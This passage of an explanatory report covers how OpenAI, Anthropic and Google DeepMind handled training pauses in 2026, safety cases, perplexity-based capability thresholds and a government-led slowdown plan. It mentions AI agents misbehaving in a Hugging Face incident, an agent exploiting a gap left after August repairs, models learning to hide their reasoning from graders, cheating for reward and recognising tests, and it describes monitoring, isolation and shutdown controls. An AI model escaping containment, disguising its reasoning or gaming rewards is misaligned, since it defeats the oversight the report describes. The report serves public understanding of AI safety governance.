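| OpenAI: August training pause | A halt only for a Critical model without specified safeguards | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest run for longer | Partly; the incident itself required nothing |
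| OpenAI: September training pause | No rule for an agent's misconduct | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | Went beyond the document |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Adequate safeguards, but no minimum score for alignment | Cancelled the release | Went beyond the document |
| Anthropic: August pause | Delay in two competitive situations | Stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Went beyond the document |
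| Anthropic: delay announced in November | The same | Postponed pretraining by at least six weeks and held back general releases | Went beyond the document |
| Google DeepMind: July to November | An accepted safety case before general release, at certain levels | Released four Gemini 4 models; no known pause | Impossible to tell from outside |

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did more than they had promised, so the record doesn't support accusing them of ignoring their own rules. But the rules seldom determined what they did. The documents available in June gave some indication of how OpenAI would treat a Critical model, but almost none of how either company would respond when its agents misbehaved.

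### What the leaders said about their readiness

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that more capable agents with the same degree of misalignment could do catastrophic damage. He wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

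Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers. He now expected that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has since begun working with, then setting common standards and limits on the speed of development within democratic countries, and finally trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

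Anthropic had forecast powerful AI by early 2027. For that to be right, AI would have to start speeding up AI research at about the time it did. Anthropic's roadmap anticipated this, but Amodei wrote that he had become convinced of the need to slow down only "over the last few months". If the company's plans had matched its forecast, it would have considered in 2025 whether a slowdown was needed.

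Several other admissions date from September. Pistillo and colleagues cite three of them in one footnote. Pachocki wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that alignment and monitoring are unsolved. Amodei wrote in his essay that there is "much more to do" before alignment training keeps up with capabilities. In *Research acceleration*, which also describes its plan for an automated researcher, OpenAI admitted that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

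A company can reasonably set a goal before it knows how to reach it safely, provided it will give up the date if it has to. OpenAI took a similar position in another September post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, writing that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". To turn that into a plan, OpenAI would have to specify what evidence of safety it would accept.

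OpenAI began to do so for one stage of training on 29 September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers write a safety case before they begin reinforcement learning on a frontier model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains how this would work. Several senior people, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

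OpenAI also advised developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, check whether models recognise tests, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. It advised against showing automated graders a model's written reasoning, because the model might then learn to disguise it. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or its use inside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for them.

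Seven weeks later, in the post of 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also acknowledged that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depended heavily on restricting what models could access. OpenAI moved from an aspiration to a working process impressively quickly, though the earliest safety cases may not have been very thorough.

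### Thresholds without a number

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published proposals for the whole industry. OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. These limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. It also wants companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

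For measuring capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, describes some problems with the measure. Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories, partly because models divide text differently. If two models each give a sentence an overall probability of one in a million, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 100 and 10 respectively, although they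 predicted the sentence equally well. Companies could agree on a correction for this.

Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which would be harder to fix. Epoch AI attributed much of the recent acceleration in capabilities to that kind of reasoning, so a company could make a model considerably more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI published its scores over time as a contribution to a shared measure, but InfoCom reports that they come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

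The essay doesn't define its thresholds numerically, so nobody can tell whether the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028 would cross the first one. OpenAI suggests that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people and automated monitors can reliably detect unsafe behaviour, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

All three companies had already tied safeguards to capability thresholds in 2025. The proposal adds a ceiling on superintelligence, even if it is aligned, and a common standard for every company. OpenAI wants a common standard because it has to make safety decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing, and it says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the standard.

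### Whether the companies managed without a plan

These five months can be read as evidence that the companies didn't need a detailed plan, because they stopped when they had to. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it only suspected the model was Critical. It later halted its most capable models for 11 days, although no published rule required this. Anthropic says no safety incident prompted its six-week delay, so it too can slow down without waiting for a failure. These decisions cost the companies money and delayed their work. They support the view, which a commentator attributed to Amodei, that a plan made in advance is of limited use.

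The other reading is that the companies were designing safeguards after the failures those safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI's own account supports this, since it wrote in November that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it shouldn't rely only on isolating its models. After the incident, it restructured its research systems to cut them off from the internet and extended its monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools. Even then, the August repairs left a gap that an agent found in September. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has now built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it.

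People presumably spent some of that delay deciding, and a faster switch wouldn't shorten that time. But a quick way to shut down agents is an obvious thing to want before training them, and building one didn't require a scientific breakthrough. A plan written in 2025 for powerful AI in 2027 could easily have included it.

The critical reading is more persuasive about preparation. The favourable one is right that companies can stop, but the usefulness of a pause depends on what they can accomplish during it. In two weeks, OpenAI's engineers could move work to safer systems and close gaps in the network, but nobody can solve alignment in that time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Anthropic's delay is less than an eighth of a year. Pausing also depends on noticing a problem while the damage is still small. By Amodei's account, nobody was hurt in the July incident and the economic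 damage was minimal, but he doesn't expect a more capable group of agents to be so harmless.

The pauses may also have been easier than future ones will be. Mowshowitz pointed out in September that Anthropic had a clear enough lead at the high end to hold back its next large models. OpenAI had just released a new flagship when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither company has yet had to stop for many months while a rival overtook it. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

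Half a dozen decisions can't show how much a matching plan would have helped, because none of the companies had one. A company with such a plan might have cut off internet access before July, or it might have prepared carefully for the wrong danger. Outsiders also know only about the incidents and pauses that companies disclosed or journalists uncovered. The companies were making these decisions under intense public attention, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so their behaviour this autumn may be a poor guide to how they would handle a problem that only their own staff knew about.

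### A plan that depends on governments

The AI Futures Project thinks better company plans wouldn't be enough. In July 2026 it published "Plan A", the proposal that Astral Codex Ten's essay introduced. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies make all their AI research public so that governments can enforce the rules, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The group expects AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and writes that the industry has "no remotely adequate plan" for controlling them.

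The group didn't expect the leading company to have much of a lead or to slow down on its own to reduce the risk of extinction. Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample, but the companies' statements mostly support the group's reasoning. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and OpenAI complained that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. A government can remove that disadvantage by applying the same rule to every company, which no company can do in its own safety plan.

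Plan A also addresses a danger that would remain even if a company's safety plan worked perfectly. A company that built superintelligence first and aligned it would control the only such systems in the world for some months, and the group thinks a handful of people could use them to take power.

The proposal needs governments that are willing to slow down, and in September they weren't. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times described it as an attempt to curb Chinese development. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't let either country inspect the other's research.
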